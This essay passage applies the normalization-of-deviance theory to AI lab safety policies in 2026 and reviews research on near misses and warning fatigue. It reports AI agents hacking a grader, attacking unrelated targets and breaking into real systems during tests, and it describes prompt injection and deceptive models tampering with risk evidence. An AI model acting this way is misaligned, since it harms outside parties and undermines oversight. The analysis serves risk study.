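The earlier promise had never been absolute. As Williams and Freund point out, the 2023 policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The 2024 version widened this exception, letting Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass one of the same thresholds without equivalent protection. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but OpenAI must first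 confirm that the risks have changed and announce the adjustment.

Clauses like these complicate Vaughan's first condition, because each standard comes with permission to lower it. If one lab releases a model without the usual safeguards, a second may use its clause to lower its own, which gives a third the same excuse. The whole industry could end up with weaker protection without any lab breaking a rule.

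### Normalizing or learning

Organizations often relax rules for good reasons, so a relaxed rule alone is weak evidence of normalized deviance. To distinguish normalization from learning, it helps to ask whether people changed the rule before or after it began to constrain them, what evidence they had, and who approved the change.

Anthropic defends its timing by saying that it acted early. According to the policy, the situation in which a careful lab would have to stop alone "has not yet arisen". But one rule was very close to taking effect. Under the old policy, once a model could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, the company had to argue that it had reduced the risk of the model pursuing harmful goals to an acceptable level. On 10 February, Anthropic (2026) stated in its public log of policy changes that its latest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not reached this threshold.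 It added that confidently ruling the threshold out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgment than it would like. Two weeks later, Version 3.0 of the policy dropped the threshold and kept a higher one, for AI that could compress two years of progress into one.

Anthropic did not use the change to avoid scrutiny of that model. It had already chosen to publish a report on the risk that Opus 4.6 would sabotage its work, and Version 3.0 commits it to a general Risk Report every three to six months. But Anthropic had nearly reached a threshold at which it would have had to argue that the risk was acceptable, and the change removed that requirement.

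Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons for the new policy. Its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, the political climate in Washington had turned against regulation, and the strongest safeguards might be impossible for one company to build alone. All three may be true, but none is evidence that the models are less dangerous than Anthropic had thought, and inconclusive tests are, if anything, a reason for more caution.

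The case differs most from Challenger here. The booster engineers had concluded that flying was safe. Anthropic said that stopping unilaterally would not make the world safer, but it did not say that passing its thresholds would be safe. Competition explains Anthropic's decision better than Vaughan's theory does, since nobody had to start seeing a warning as normal.

Judging a lab against its rivals can still gradually weaken safety standards. If each lab asks only whether it adds much to the danger the others already pose, each lab's failings make the others' look smaller. Anthropic has some safeguards against this. It promises to acknowledge when its models pose a significant risk in absolute terms. If a comparison with rivals is a major factor in a decision to proceed, the report must be approved by both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to protect the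 company's public mission.

Approval of the policy itself stayed within the company's governance. Under Version 3.0, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust, without needing a regulator's agreement.

Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but came round to it. They argue that it is better to admit a constraint than to keep a promise nobody would honour, and they had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. The old rule also gave the company a reason not to notice that a model had crossed a threshold, because noticing would bring heavy burdens or even a halt. This is a good argument for candour, but Williams and Freund also think that dropping the promise makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and they fault the company for having let people believe the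 promise was binding. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* records that many outside observers went further and concluded that Anthropic had broken its word.

Two smaller changes fit the pattern of a loosened standard more closely. In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its stricter security standard just as it put the standard into effect for the first time. It amended a footnote to say that the standard did not have to cover sophisticated insiders or insiders working for a state. Until then, the footnote had excluded only insiders who were both highly sophisticated and compromised by a state. In its notice, Anthropic called this a minor revision and mentioned no finding that insiders had become less of a threat.

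The other change, in October 2024, is easier to defend. Anthropic had promised to test its models at least every three months. It reported that its latest tests were three days late, and then extended the interval to six months. The company explained that the short interval had led to rushed tests, and that the extra days had let its staff draw out the models' abilities more fully. A new rule can be an improvement, even if it looks like an excuse for breaking the old one, if it makes dangers easier to find.

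### Models that broke into real systems

OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their models had acted against real computer systems without permission. These events of summer 2026 were closer to a burned O-ring than any change of policy was, because they were direct signs that something had gone wrong.

OpenAI's case was more serious. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes a swarm of AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) that attacked targets unrelated to their task. Some agents sacrificed themselves for the group's success, and the swarm tried to hack the program that was grading it. People call this the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident (Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models). Nobody was hurt, and the economic damage was minimal.

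Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four of the company's own cases. In each, an outside partner had built a test of hacking skills and told Claude that it was working in a simulation with no internet. A configuration error had connected Claude to the real internet, and it gained unauthorized access to other people's systems. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed them on 30 July. It found the fourth, which dated from January, in August while collecting transcripts to share with METR, an independent organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

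These incidents meet Vaughan's first two conditions. The tests were supposed to stay inside a simulation but did not. The incidents also nearly meet the third condition, a review that makes the event acceptable. In a letter to Congress, Anthropic wrote that they were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and not as evidence that the models had bad goals. Mulloy explained away an eroded ring in much the same way in 1985. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the quotation from the letter as part of a list of criticisms by Nathan Calvin, who investigates AI companies.

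A faulty connection explains how Claude reached the internet. It explains less about what Claude did there, although a model that believes it is in a simulation has some excuse for attacking what it finds. It also doesn't explain what happened at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that deliberately allowed internet access when it tested a model called Claude Mythos 5. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond its task in ways that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

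Anthropic later retracted the letter's claim, and Amodei conceded that the company could have handled it better. The company also stopped part of the work in October by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The UK institute no longer gives models internet access by default in its hacking tests. NASA took no comparable step after the worst burns of 1985.

The fifth condition also holds only in part. Amodei thought again even though no serious harm had forced anyone to. He named the OpenAI incident as one of two reasons the industry must slow down, and warned that a more capable swarm might take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. He also urged every lab to act as if the incident had happened to it. So far this looks more like learning than normalizing. But cutting off the internet only limits what models can do during a test. Customers will later give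 the same models internet access, so the models' behaviour has to be safe then too.

### Low risk, because the models are still limited

When AI leaders give a 10% or 25% chance of disaster, they are talking about future AI. Anthropic publishes much lower estimates for its existing models, in words rather than numbers. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the risk that the company's models would act on harmful goals and so contribute to a catastrophe as "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, rated it "low".

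This makes the labs more like NASA. Nobody at a lab is ever asked to approve a 25% chance of disaster, only one more model whose own risk is low. Both estimates can be right if the danger comes from models that do not exist yet. But in that case, one of these approvals will eventually be wrong, and the people who give it will already have given many correct ones.

The ratings rose from "very low" to "low," and people who had grown numb to the evidence would have had little reason to raise them. However, Anthropic has not tied any particular action to the difference between the two ratings.

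METR has reviewed the reasoning behind these ratings several times. In May, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's February report, which put the risk from AI that automates research at "very low". METR agreed with the conclusion but wrote that it would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone. That evidence included a small staff survey in which Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests.

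In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the August report's section on misalignment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was again that the risk was low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version suggested to them that the company's monitoring was weaker than it appeared from outside.

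In November, a third review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), found that the risk from the models of mid-July was low, but called it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic had revised its thresholds in the meantime. In April it explained that AI had to double the rate of progress in AI's overall abilities, and that doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough. The company called this a clarification, but it is harder for a model to meet than the other reading, since faster researchers still have to wait for computing power. By 8 July, when Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect, the company had issued four revisions in less than five months.

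Feynman's test for the O-rings, whether people know what limits the damage, applies here too. METR says the models' own weaknesses limit it. That may well be correct, but the labs spend most of their money trying to remove those weaknesses. A rating of "low" in July is therefore little evidence about the next model, and a lab that took comfort from several such ratings in a row would be repeating NASA's mistake.

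At NASA, doubts grew weaker as they were passed up to management, whereas METR published its doubts. Anthropic could have vetoed the October review, but it did not, and it redacted nothing.

### Trusting agents because they worked last time

Some people use Vaughan's term for something narrower than the race to build powerful AI. Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, applies it to companies that trust the output of AI models they know to be unreliable. His main example is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or an email, and a model that reads the text obeys them. Nobody has a dependable defence, yet more and more companies let agents read web pages and emails and act on what they read. Rehberger says these companies lower their guard or drop human oversight because "it worked last time" (quoted in Willison, 2025, *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*).

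This use fits the five conditions better than the charge about extinction does. Long before chatbots, security engineers had a standard of treating text from strangers as untrusted. Researchers keep demonstrating attacks that violate it, and companies continue because no attack has yet done spectacular damage. Rehberger describes something a little different from the events at NASA. Engineers there reviewed each burn at length, while many companies that deploy agents may never have held a review.

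The narrow problem also affects the labs' safety work. Anthropic's first search for break-ins relied on AI agents, and it missed the set of transcripts that contained the fourth case. For the second, larger search, Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that an initial scan had flagged, so Anthropic was using Claude to find out whether Claude had misbehaved. People could hardly have read them all, and the second search did find all four known cases again, which is some evidence that it worked. But Anthropic warns in Version 3.0 that AI may do much of the analysis behind its risk assessments, and that a deceptive model could then tamper with the evidence. If such checks keep finding nothing, staff will need a way to tell whether there was no misbehavior or the checks missed it.

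### Attempts to set a limit

In the autumn of 2026, the leaders of two labs began to propose the kind of standard that had been missing. Under Amodei's September plan, each frontier lab would first give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would next agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, and governments would then seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. In November, Amodei outlined legislation that includes compulsory risk assessments, audits, and a "speed limit" on AI that builds its own successors.

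At the end of that month, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that the labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The Next Web reported the plan in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). The limits would rise over time, and a lab would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. These limits apply to capability, whereas Starr's applied to deaths. Limiting capability makes sense if METR is right that the risk is low now because capabilities are weak.

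Model capabilities are difficult to measure. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of ten means that the model is on average as unsure of the next word as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words, so a lower score is better. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate, but objected that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and that labs could easily game it. He added that it would push labs towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks, and which could make a model much more capable without improving its score.

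Kaplan's objections are serious, because a standard that people can meet on paper while the danger grows may be worse than none. But they concern how a limit would be measured, and the case for having one still stands. Several measures together, with outsiders choosing some of the tests, would be harder to game than one.

Dave Karpf, who has long written about the manifestos of technology executives, thinks the companies should not be setting these limits at all. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei is sincere, but expects him to revise his proposals whenever they hinder Anthropic. Amodei had compared his embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf answers that bank supervisors are there because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. He expects evaluators without that backing to behave like Arthur Andersen, the accounting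 firm that approved the books of the energy company Enron before its collapse. They would work beside lab employees who earn several times as much, and many would eventually apply for jobs at the lab.

Karpf is less fair when he says that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself. The September essay already called on governments to bind the other labs, and the November one proposes laws. Karpf has a stronger case on who writes those laws. According to Calvin's list, a draft bill that Anthropic shared with Congress would have overridden significant parts of state law and made it very hard for the federal government to block a model. Amodei agreed that Anthropic could have handled the bill better. The removal of the pause also fits the pattern Karpf predicts, since Anthropic withdrew a voluntary promise when keeping it began to look disadvantageous.

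The first evidence on embedded evaluators partly supports both sides. 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that on 15 October Anthropic began giving six METR staff nearly the same access as its own risk team and gave up any veto over their risk analysis. NASA's outside safety regulators never had such close access. Three weeks later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared with its main conclusions about risk intact. But Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose that the redactions existed and describe some of them, but it has no power to order a lab to stop.

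## What a run without disaster does and does not show

By December 2026 the labs had released a series of models without a catastrophe. Someone who worries less as a result may be responding to the evidence or may have become habituated to the risk. Habituation becomes a serious possibility if their estimate of the risk has fallen much further than the years without a catastrophe justify and they can give no other reason. A rough calculation using probability theory gives the size of the justified fall, which is often small.

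### Twenty-four safe flights

Before Challenger, the shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew. Managers put the risk of such a loss at 1 in 100,000 per flight, while some engineers told Feynman it was about 1 in 100. Comparing how likely the record was under each figure shows how strongly it favors the managers' estimate.

If the risk of disaster was 1 in 100 per flight, the chance of 24 successes in a row was 0.99^24, or about 79%. If the risk was 1 in 100,000, as the managers believed, the chance was about 99.98%, which is only 1.27 times as high. Someone who began by giving each figure an even chance should therefore have ended up 56% confident in the managers' figure. It would have taken about 230 safe flights in a row to make the record ten times as likely under their figure as under the other.

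A single failure is much stronger evidence than a run of successes. The loss of a shuttle is 1,000 times as likely if the risk per flight is 1 in 100 as if it is 1 in 100,000. After Challenger, the whole record of 25 flights was therefore nearly 800 times as likely under the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 as under the lower one.

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gave a rule for estimating the chance of failure without a prior estimate. After n successes and no failures, the chance that the next attempt fails is 1 in n + 2. For the shuttle's 25th flight, that gives 1 in 26, or just under 4%. The rule assumes that every failure rate from 0% to 100% was equally likely at the outset, which implies a 50% chance that the first shuttle flight would fail. It also assumes that every flight carries the same risk, but launching in freezing weather was riskier. The rule uses no information about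 rockets, so it is a coincidence that the result is close to the 1-in-25 failure rate of earlier rockets.

Counting landings also leaves out most of what NASA knew. A flight that landed with an O-ring burned far past the predicted limit counts as a success, though any engineer who saw the ring should have been more worried than before.

### The same sum for AI

For AI there is no failure rate per flight, only a person's stated odds for some longer period. Call those odds *p*. Let *s* be the share of the risk that fell in the part of the period that has already passed. At the start, the chance of a disaster in that first part was *ps*, so the chance of getting through it was 1 − *ps*. The chance of a disaster in the remaining part was *p*(1 − *s*). Once people have got through the first part, the odds become

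*p*(1 − *s*) / (1 − *ps*).

If *p* is 20%, then 200 out of 1,000 worlds like ours have a disaster at some point. If only 5% of the risk fell in the time already passed, 10 worlds have had their disaster and 190 of the remaining 990 still have one coming, which is 19.2%. If half the risk fell in that time, 100 worlds have had their disaster and 100 of the remaining 900 still have one coming, which is 11.1%. So the same years without disaster can justify a trivial drop in the estimate or a large one, depending on when the speaker thought the danger would come.

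Most people who give these odds place the danger in future, more capable systems, so their *s* is close to zero. Getting through a year in which no model could cause a catastrophe is almost no evidence about the years when models can. A lab chief whose estimate drops from 20% to 5% because "nothing has happened" would have to believe that about 79% of the danger had already passed.

Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994), in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, derived the same formula for someone looking through a desk for a letter that may not be there. They also showed that as the person searches more drawers without finding the letter, the chance that it is in the desk falls, but the chance that it is in the next drawer rises, because fewer drawers are left.

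One of their examples comes from a Graham Greene novel, in which a rich man invites six guests to pull crackers from a barrel. He says that one cracker contains a bomb, but he may be bluffing. If the chance of a bomb is 1 in 2, the first guest has a 1 in 12 chance of being blown up. If the first five guests survive, the sixth should lower her estimate of the chance that there was ever a bomb from 1 in 2 to 1 in 7. But any bomb must now be in her cracker, so her chance of being blown up is also 1 in 7, higher than the first guest's.

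The effect is stronger when the risk is concentrated late. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forecast gives a 20% chance of disaster over ten years, with one percentage point of that in the first five. The risk then averages about 0.2% a year in the first five years and about 3.8% a year in the last five. After five years without disaster, someone who holds this forecast should be slightly more hopeful about the whole period but much more careful about the next year.

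Few people reason this way unaided. Falk and colleagues gave 61 students problems about the desk and about a late-night bus that might have stopped running. Only 12 saw that the overall chance falls while the chance for the next step rises, and nobody got a full set of numbers right. In 43 of the 122 answers, students kept the overall chance the same however many drawers turned out to be empty. One student wrote, "The probability that the letter is in the desk is 80%, and that's it!"

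A leader who repeats the same p(doom) every year may be making the students' mistake, so a steady estimate doesn't show sound reasoning. Keeping the same number can also be correct, since bad news from the labs may offset the reassurance of years without disaster. A forecast for "the next decade", like Hubinger's, also covers a different ten years each time he repeats it.

A period without disaster is stronger evidence against a forecast that put the danger early. If someone said that a generation of models would probably cause a catastrophe, and millions of people have since used those models for two years without one, most of the risk in that forecast has passed. The forecaster should sharply lower their stated odds of catastrophe, and others may reasonably trust their next forecast less.

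The quiet record is weaker evidence against moderate odds. A critic who thinks there was never any risk would have expected the quiet years with certainty. Someone who said 20%, with half the risk in the time already passed, would have given them a 90% chance. The ratio is 1.11, so the record supports the critic even less than the 24 safe flights supported NASA's managers. The record is stronger evidence against extreme odds. If half the risk in Yampolskiy's 99.99% had fallen in the past, the quiet record would be twice as likely on the critic's view as on his. By the formula, though, his figure would only fall to 99.98%. People who begin almost certain barely change their estimates, which is a reason to be suspicious of near-certainty.

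A figure like Amodei's 25% has no end date, so nobody can say what share of the risk has passed, and no number of years without disaster could count against it. This is a fair criticism of the forecast, however serious one thinks the danger is.

Extinction raises a further problem because it leaves no survivors, so anyone looking back sees a record without it, however high the risk was. Philosophers disagree about how much this weakens the inference from survival to safety, but it is no reason to take more comfort from the record.

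### Lucky escapes

A near miss is an event that could have ended in disaster and by luck did not. It contains more information than a year in which nothing could have gone wrong, but people often draw the wrong lesson from it. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley, decision researchers at Georgetown University's business school, have run much of the research on near misses.

*How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008) reports a study in which students and NASA employees and contractors read about a project manager whose decisions led to a success, a near miss or a failure, and then rated the manager. They rated the manager who had a near miss about as highly as the one who succeeded, and rated both differently from the one who failed. The people from NASA did this too, although they had more reason than most to know the difference between a near miss and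 a success.

A second set of experiments, by Dillon and Tinsley, tested what people do after a near miss. Students played a game in which they planned a vehicle's daily operations using estimates of wheel damage, with payoffs that depended on the result. All of them saw data on past failures, and some also read a paragraph about near misses. Those who read it chose the riskier option more often.

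Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011) then asked people whether they would buy flood insurance for a house in a hurricane-prone area. According to ASIS International's *Prior Near-Misses Make People Overconfident in Emergency Situations* (2011), about 100 people took part, some of them MBA students. One group heard nothing about earlier storms, another heard of a near miss the year before, and a third heard of near misses in each of the past three seasons. People who heard of near misses were less likely to buy the insurance. Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security* reports the same result for specialists in risk and natural disasters, and that near misses also made people less willing to evacuate.

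Buying less insurance after a house has come through three storms unharmed may be partly learning rather than a mistake, because the house may really be sturdier or better placed than its neighbours. The 2008 paper addresses this possibility better than the insurance study does. Dillon and Tinsley distinguish the risk people feel from the probability they would calculate, and conclude that a near miss lowers the felt risk without necessarily lowering the calculated probability. In *Close encounters*, Dillon explains the later work in a similar way, saying that people come to see the event as less dangerous while their estimate of its likelihood stays the same.

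If that is right, asking AI leaders for their odds of catastrophe is a poor way to find out whether they have become habituated to the risk. A lab chief could sincerely say 20% both before and after a near miss, and still take more risks after it.

How people interpret a near miss also affects the risks they take afterwards. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) compared near misses that people saw as disasters that did not occur with near misses that they saw as disasters that almost happened. The settings were hurricane evacuation, a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season and deep-water oil drilling, and the participants differed in how much they knew about the hazards. According to the abstract, reprinted in Schneier's *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (2015), people who saw a disaster that did not occur underestimated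 the later danger and made riskier decisions, while seeing one that almost happened countered this effect and encouraged precautions. If the model break-ins of 2026 were near misses, lab staff who remember them as attacks that almost spread may therefore take more precautions than staff who remember a faulty connection that did little harm.

### How well the results have held up

The same researchers found the effect again in *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2015). People who learned of a harmless near miss took fewer precautions against a hurricane than people who learned of no near miss or of one with visible bad consequences. Their general willingness to take risks had not changed, but they had become more optimistic, which accounted for at least part of the difference.

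Support from other laboratories is less direct. *On the Counterfactual Nature of Gambling Near‐misses* describes two experiments in which 51 and 104 participants spun a wheel of fortune. They felt luckier when the wheel stopped close to a heavy penalty, although they had won nothing. This fits the idea that an escape changes how people feel, but a small bet on a wheel is very different from a decision to release a model.

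Outside the laboratory, results are mixed on whether near misses reassure people. AIHA's *Interpreting Near Misses*, written for workplace safety professionals, goes too far in calling the research "unequivocal" that they do. Bakkensen, Ding and Ma cite a study of a county that had a near miss, where the price of homes in flood zones fell 19% relative to other homes, so buyers there seem to have been alarmed. In *Do social influences, awareness, or experience matter*, a survey of agricultural students in Ireland, the 106 who had a close call in the past year tended to rate the risks of farm work higher.

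These findings fit the theory if the home buyers and the students saw a disaster that almost happened. That may be true, but any result can be made to fit if the kind of near miss is decided after seeing how people reacted. The 2012 experiments avoid this problem because the researchers chose the description in advance.

People also seem to do better when somebody tells them the odds and assures them that the odds have not changed, but nobody can give lab staff that assurance about AI. In an online experiment in *Insurance Decision-Making For Rare Events* (Kunreuther and Pauly, 2015), participants bought hurricane insurance over several periods, knowing the probability and size of the loss, and 63% made choices consistent with weighing the two in the standard way.

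The evidence on repeated escapes is more limited than the evidence on single ones. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Freezing-Rain Experience and Household Preparedness*, surveyed 533 households in five Chinese cities. Their statistical model estimated that households that had been through several ice storms with little disruption had a 75% chance of treating the hazard as normal and only a 12% chance of being well prepared for a power cut. But the survey questioned people who were easy to recruit, at a single point in time, and it cannot show that the mild storms caused the lack of preparation. A household with a sound roof and a reliable stove would also report little disruption, little worry and few supplies, and it might be right to worry and prepare so little.

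## How people get used to warnings

People can also stop reacting to a warning without changing their estimate of the danger. This is called habituation. Someone who works all day beside a beeping truck, for example, tends to stop noticing the beep, even if he still thinks the truck is dangerous. Experiments show that people habituate to warnings they encounter many times a day. The evidence is much less clear for tornado warnings, which are rarer, and stated catastrophe odds differ from both kinds of warning.

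### What counts as habituation

Florida State University's *Characteristics of Habituation* summarizes nine features of habituation that Richard Thompson and Alden Spencer listed in 1966. As a stimulus repeats, the response to it weakens, usually quickly at first and then more slowly. If the stimulus stops for a while, the response tends to recover. Over several rounds of repetition and recovery, the response weakens faster each time. Frequent stimuli lose their effect sooner than rare ones, and weak stimuli sooner than strong ones.

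Four decades later, a group of specialists reviewed the list and made few changes. Their revised version, quoted in *A Quantitative Account of the Behavioral Characteristics of Habituation* (Uribe-Bahamonde, Becerra and colleagues, 2019), allows that recovery can be only partial. It also adds a tenth feature, that some effects of repetition can last for hours, days or weeks.

Habituation is largely specific to one stimulus. Someone who no longer notices a ticking clock will still notice a new noise, although the effect can spread to similar clocks. A slammed door may make them notice the clock again, which psychologists call dishabituation, but this stops working after enough slams. Habituation can also be specific to a place. *Context-Specific Habituation* (Dissegna, Turatto and Chiandetti, 2021) describes habituation as learning to ignore irrelevant stimuli and reviews evidence that this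 learning sometimes applies only in the setting where it happened.

Several other things can look like habituation. Suppose an office fire alarm goes off every week, and an employee no longer gets up from her desk. If she has habituated, she barely notices the alarm, but a different sound would make her look up. She may instead be tired, in which case she would also be slow to answer the phone. Her response may also have undergone extinction, which happens when a learned response to a signal fades because the event it predicted no longer follows. Her heart used to race because she had learned that the alarm meant fire, and after fifty alarms without a fire it no longer does. She may also notice the alarm but not believe it, because the last fifty were false. Or she may believe there is a fire but stay put because she trusts the sprinklers, much as some drivers go faster once they have better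 brakes.

A new alarm tone would help an employee who has habituated, but it would do little for one who doesn't believe the alarm. She needs the building to have fewer false alarms. Unlike habituation, disbelief in the alarm and trust in the sprinklers are judgments, and they may be correct.

### Warnings on screens and building sites

The best evidence that habituation changes what people do comes from computer security. Most earlier studies had tested people in a single session, but Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, put 15 people in a brain scanner for half an hour a day on five consecutive days. Each day the participants saw 40 security warnings, four times each, mixed with pictures of ordinary software. Half of the warnings always looked the same, while the others changed between showings, for instance by turning red or jiggling. The researchers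 also added 20 new pictures every day to distinguish habituation from tiredness.

Activity in the brain areas that process images fell as the warnings repeated, and the participants looked at them less thoroughly. Their gaze settled on an average of 9.1 points per viewing on the first day and 7.35 on the fifth. Attention partly recovered overnight, but by the last day the scans no longer showed a clear recovery. The decline was slower for the warnings that changed.

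People in a scanner have no real decision to make, so the second experiment took place on the participants' own phones. For 15 weekdays, 102 students downloaded and ranked three apps a day from an online store the researchers had secretly built. Before each download, a notice listed the permissions the app requested. The researchers had told the students never to install an app that requested any of four permissions, such as deleting their photos or charging their credit card. At the start, the students turned down 87% of these apps. After three weeks, those who had always seen the same notice design turned down 55%, and those who had seen changing designs turned down 76%.

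Nothing bad happened to students who installed a risky app, so some may have concluded that the warnings were empty. That would be disbelief or extinction, but neither easily explains the gap between the two groups, because a warning's new colour or layout gives no evidence about whether an app is safe. So at least part of the decline was probably habituation.

At the end, Vance and colleagues asked the students how concerned they had been about each permission. Concern about the four risky ones averaged 6.03 on a scale from 1 to 7, even though many students had been installing apps that asked for them. Some may only have been repeating what the researchers had told them was dangerous. Even so, their behavior no longer matched their stated concern, as can happen after a near miss, and a survey alone would have missed the problem.

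Warnings can keep some effect despite repetition. *The Impact of Multidimensional Warning Messages on Payment Security Behavior*, a 2026 report on two laboratory experiments, found that fraud warnings slowed people down before they made a mobile payment, most of all when the risk was moderate. But slowing down is not the same as deciding not to pay, and the result is little evidence of how people respond after weeks of warnings.

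In *Reducing Risk Habituation to Struck-By Hazards in a Road Construction Environment*, Kim, Anderson and Ahn (2021) studied how people get used to physical danger. Thirty-two construction and engineering students wore virtual-reality headsets and cleared debris from a road with a real broomstick. A sweeping machine repeatedly drove up behind them with its alarm beeping, then backed away. The longer the students worked, the closer they let the machine come before looking round. Once a student had failed to check on it more than 11 times, the machine kept coming and hit them unless they got out of the way. A truck could also reverse into their lane.

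In the first session, 24 of the 32 students had a simulated accident. A week later, those 24 checked on the machine in 70% of its approaches, up from 38%. The other eight went from 71% to 78%, a difference that could easily be chance. The accident probably helped, but it is hard to say how much, because the researchers did not randomly assign who would have one. Accidents happened mostly to the least attentive students, who had the most room to improve. In the second session, 10 of the 24 had another accident, while six of the other eight had their first. This also suggests that students learned something from the first accident, though eight is a very small group.

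When Kim and colleagues asked the students why they had stopped checking, most said they were concentrating on the debris and that the machines seemed to be moving normally and posed no threat. The belief that the machines posed no threat was fairly reasonable, since they had backed away every time. So the experiment mixes habituation with the kind of inference NASA's managers drew from safe landings.

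Kim has since worked with real construction workers. ASME's *Immersive Tech on the Alert* quotes him as saying that their brains give less attention to alarms over time, "even though they continue to hear them". He told Texas A&M University (2026) that accidents happen at the moment workers tune out the alarms to focus on their task. This is plausible, but the virtual-reality study measured where people looked, so a link to real injuries needs other evidence.

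Nurses have a similar problem, called alarm fatigue, with bedside monitors. Many of the alarms go off when the patient needs no treatment, so a nurse who responds slowly may have habituated or may have learned, correctly, that an alarm seldom means trouble. LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, reviews laboratory studies that support the second explanation, including one in which people responded more slowly to an alarm the less often it was right.

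### Crying wolf

The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz wrote a book in the 1980s about how false alarms weaken later warnings. This is called the cry-wolf effect, after Aesop's fable of the shepherd boy who shouted "wolf" so often for no reason that nobody came when a wolf attacked. The farmers heard him but thought he was lying, so they ignored him out of disbelief rather than habituation.

About three in four tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared parts of the country with different false-alarm rates, using casualty records from 1986 onward. Tornadoes killed and injured more people where a larger share of warnings had been false, even after the researchers adjusted for the tornadoes' strength and frequency and for how early the warnings came.

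For *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019), Lim, Liu and Egnoto surveyed 4,162 residents of the southeastern states in 2016 and matched their answers to each county's record of warnings over the previous five years. A county's false-alarm rate did not predict whether residents said they had taken shelter or other precautions. It also did not predict how common residents thought false alarms were, and people generally believed the warnings were more accurate than they were. Residents who thought false alarms were frequent were more likely to say they had acted, perhaps because people who follow the weather closely notice more false alarms and also take more care.

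The survey was poorly suited to finding an effect. The average false-alarm rate in the respondents' counties was about 87%, and about 30% of them lived where every warning had been false. Comparing people who have almost all had many false alarms reveals little about the effect of having fewer. The casualty study has the advantage of not depending on people's memories of what they did, but places with poor warnings may differ from other places in ways that the researchers did not measure. Lim and colleagues also cite one study in which false alarms and missed tornadoes both lowered trust in the National Weather Service, but another in which experience of false alarms made no significant difference to whether people expected to shelter.

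This evidence fits a modest cry-wolf effect better than a large one or none. Missed tornadoes also lowered trust, and a forecaster who issues fewer warnings to seem more reliable will eventually fail to warn of a real tornado.

### Adding a number to the warning

Forecasters might avoid this dilemma by giving the odds. When no frost comes, a forecaster who predicted one looks mistaken, but one who gave a 30% chance does not. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, tested whether giving the odds helps. The experiment comes from LeClerc's doctoral thesis, which describes it in detail.

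LeClerc analyzed the results of 354 students who played the manager of a road maintenance company over 60 winter nights. Each night they could pay $1,000 to salt the roads. If they didn't and the temperature fell to freezing, they paid a $5,000 penalty. Salting was worth the money whenever the chance of a freeze was at least 20%, since a 20% chance of losing $5,000 costs $1,000 on average. A control group saw only the temperature forecast, while the other students also got nightly advice from a computer aid. Depending on the student, the aid recommended salting once the chance of a freeze reached 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%. Half of the students with an aid also saw the probability of a freeze.

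Recommending salt only at a higher probability of freezing reduced false alarms, but it left more of the 18 freezing nights without a recommendation. Students rated their trust in the forecasts from 1 (not at all) to 6 (completely).

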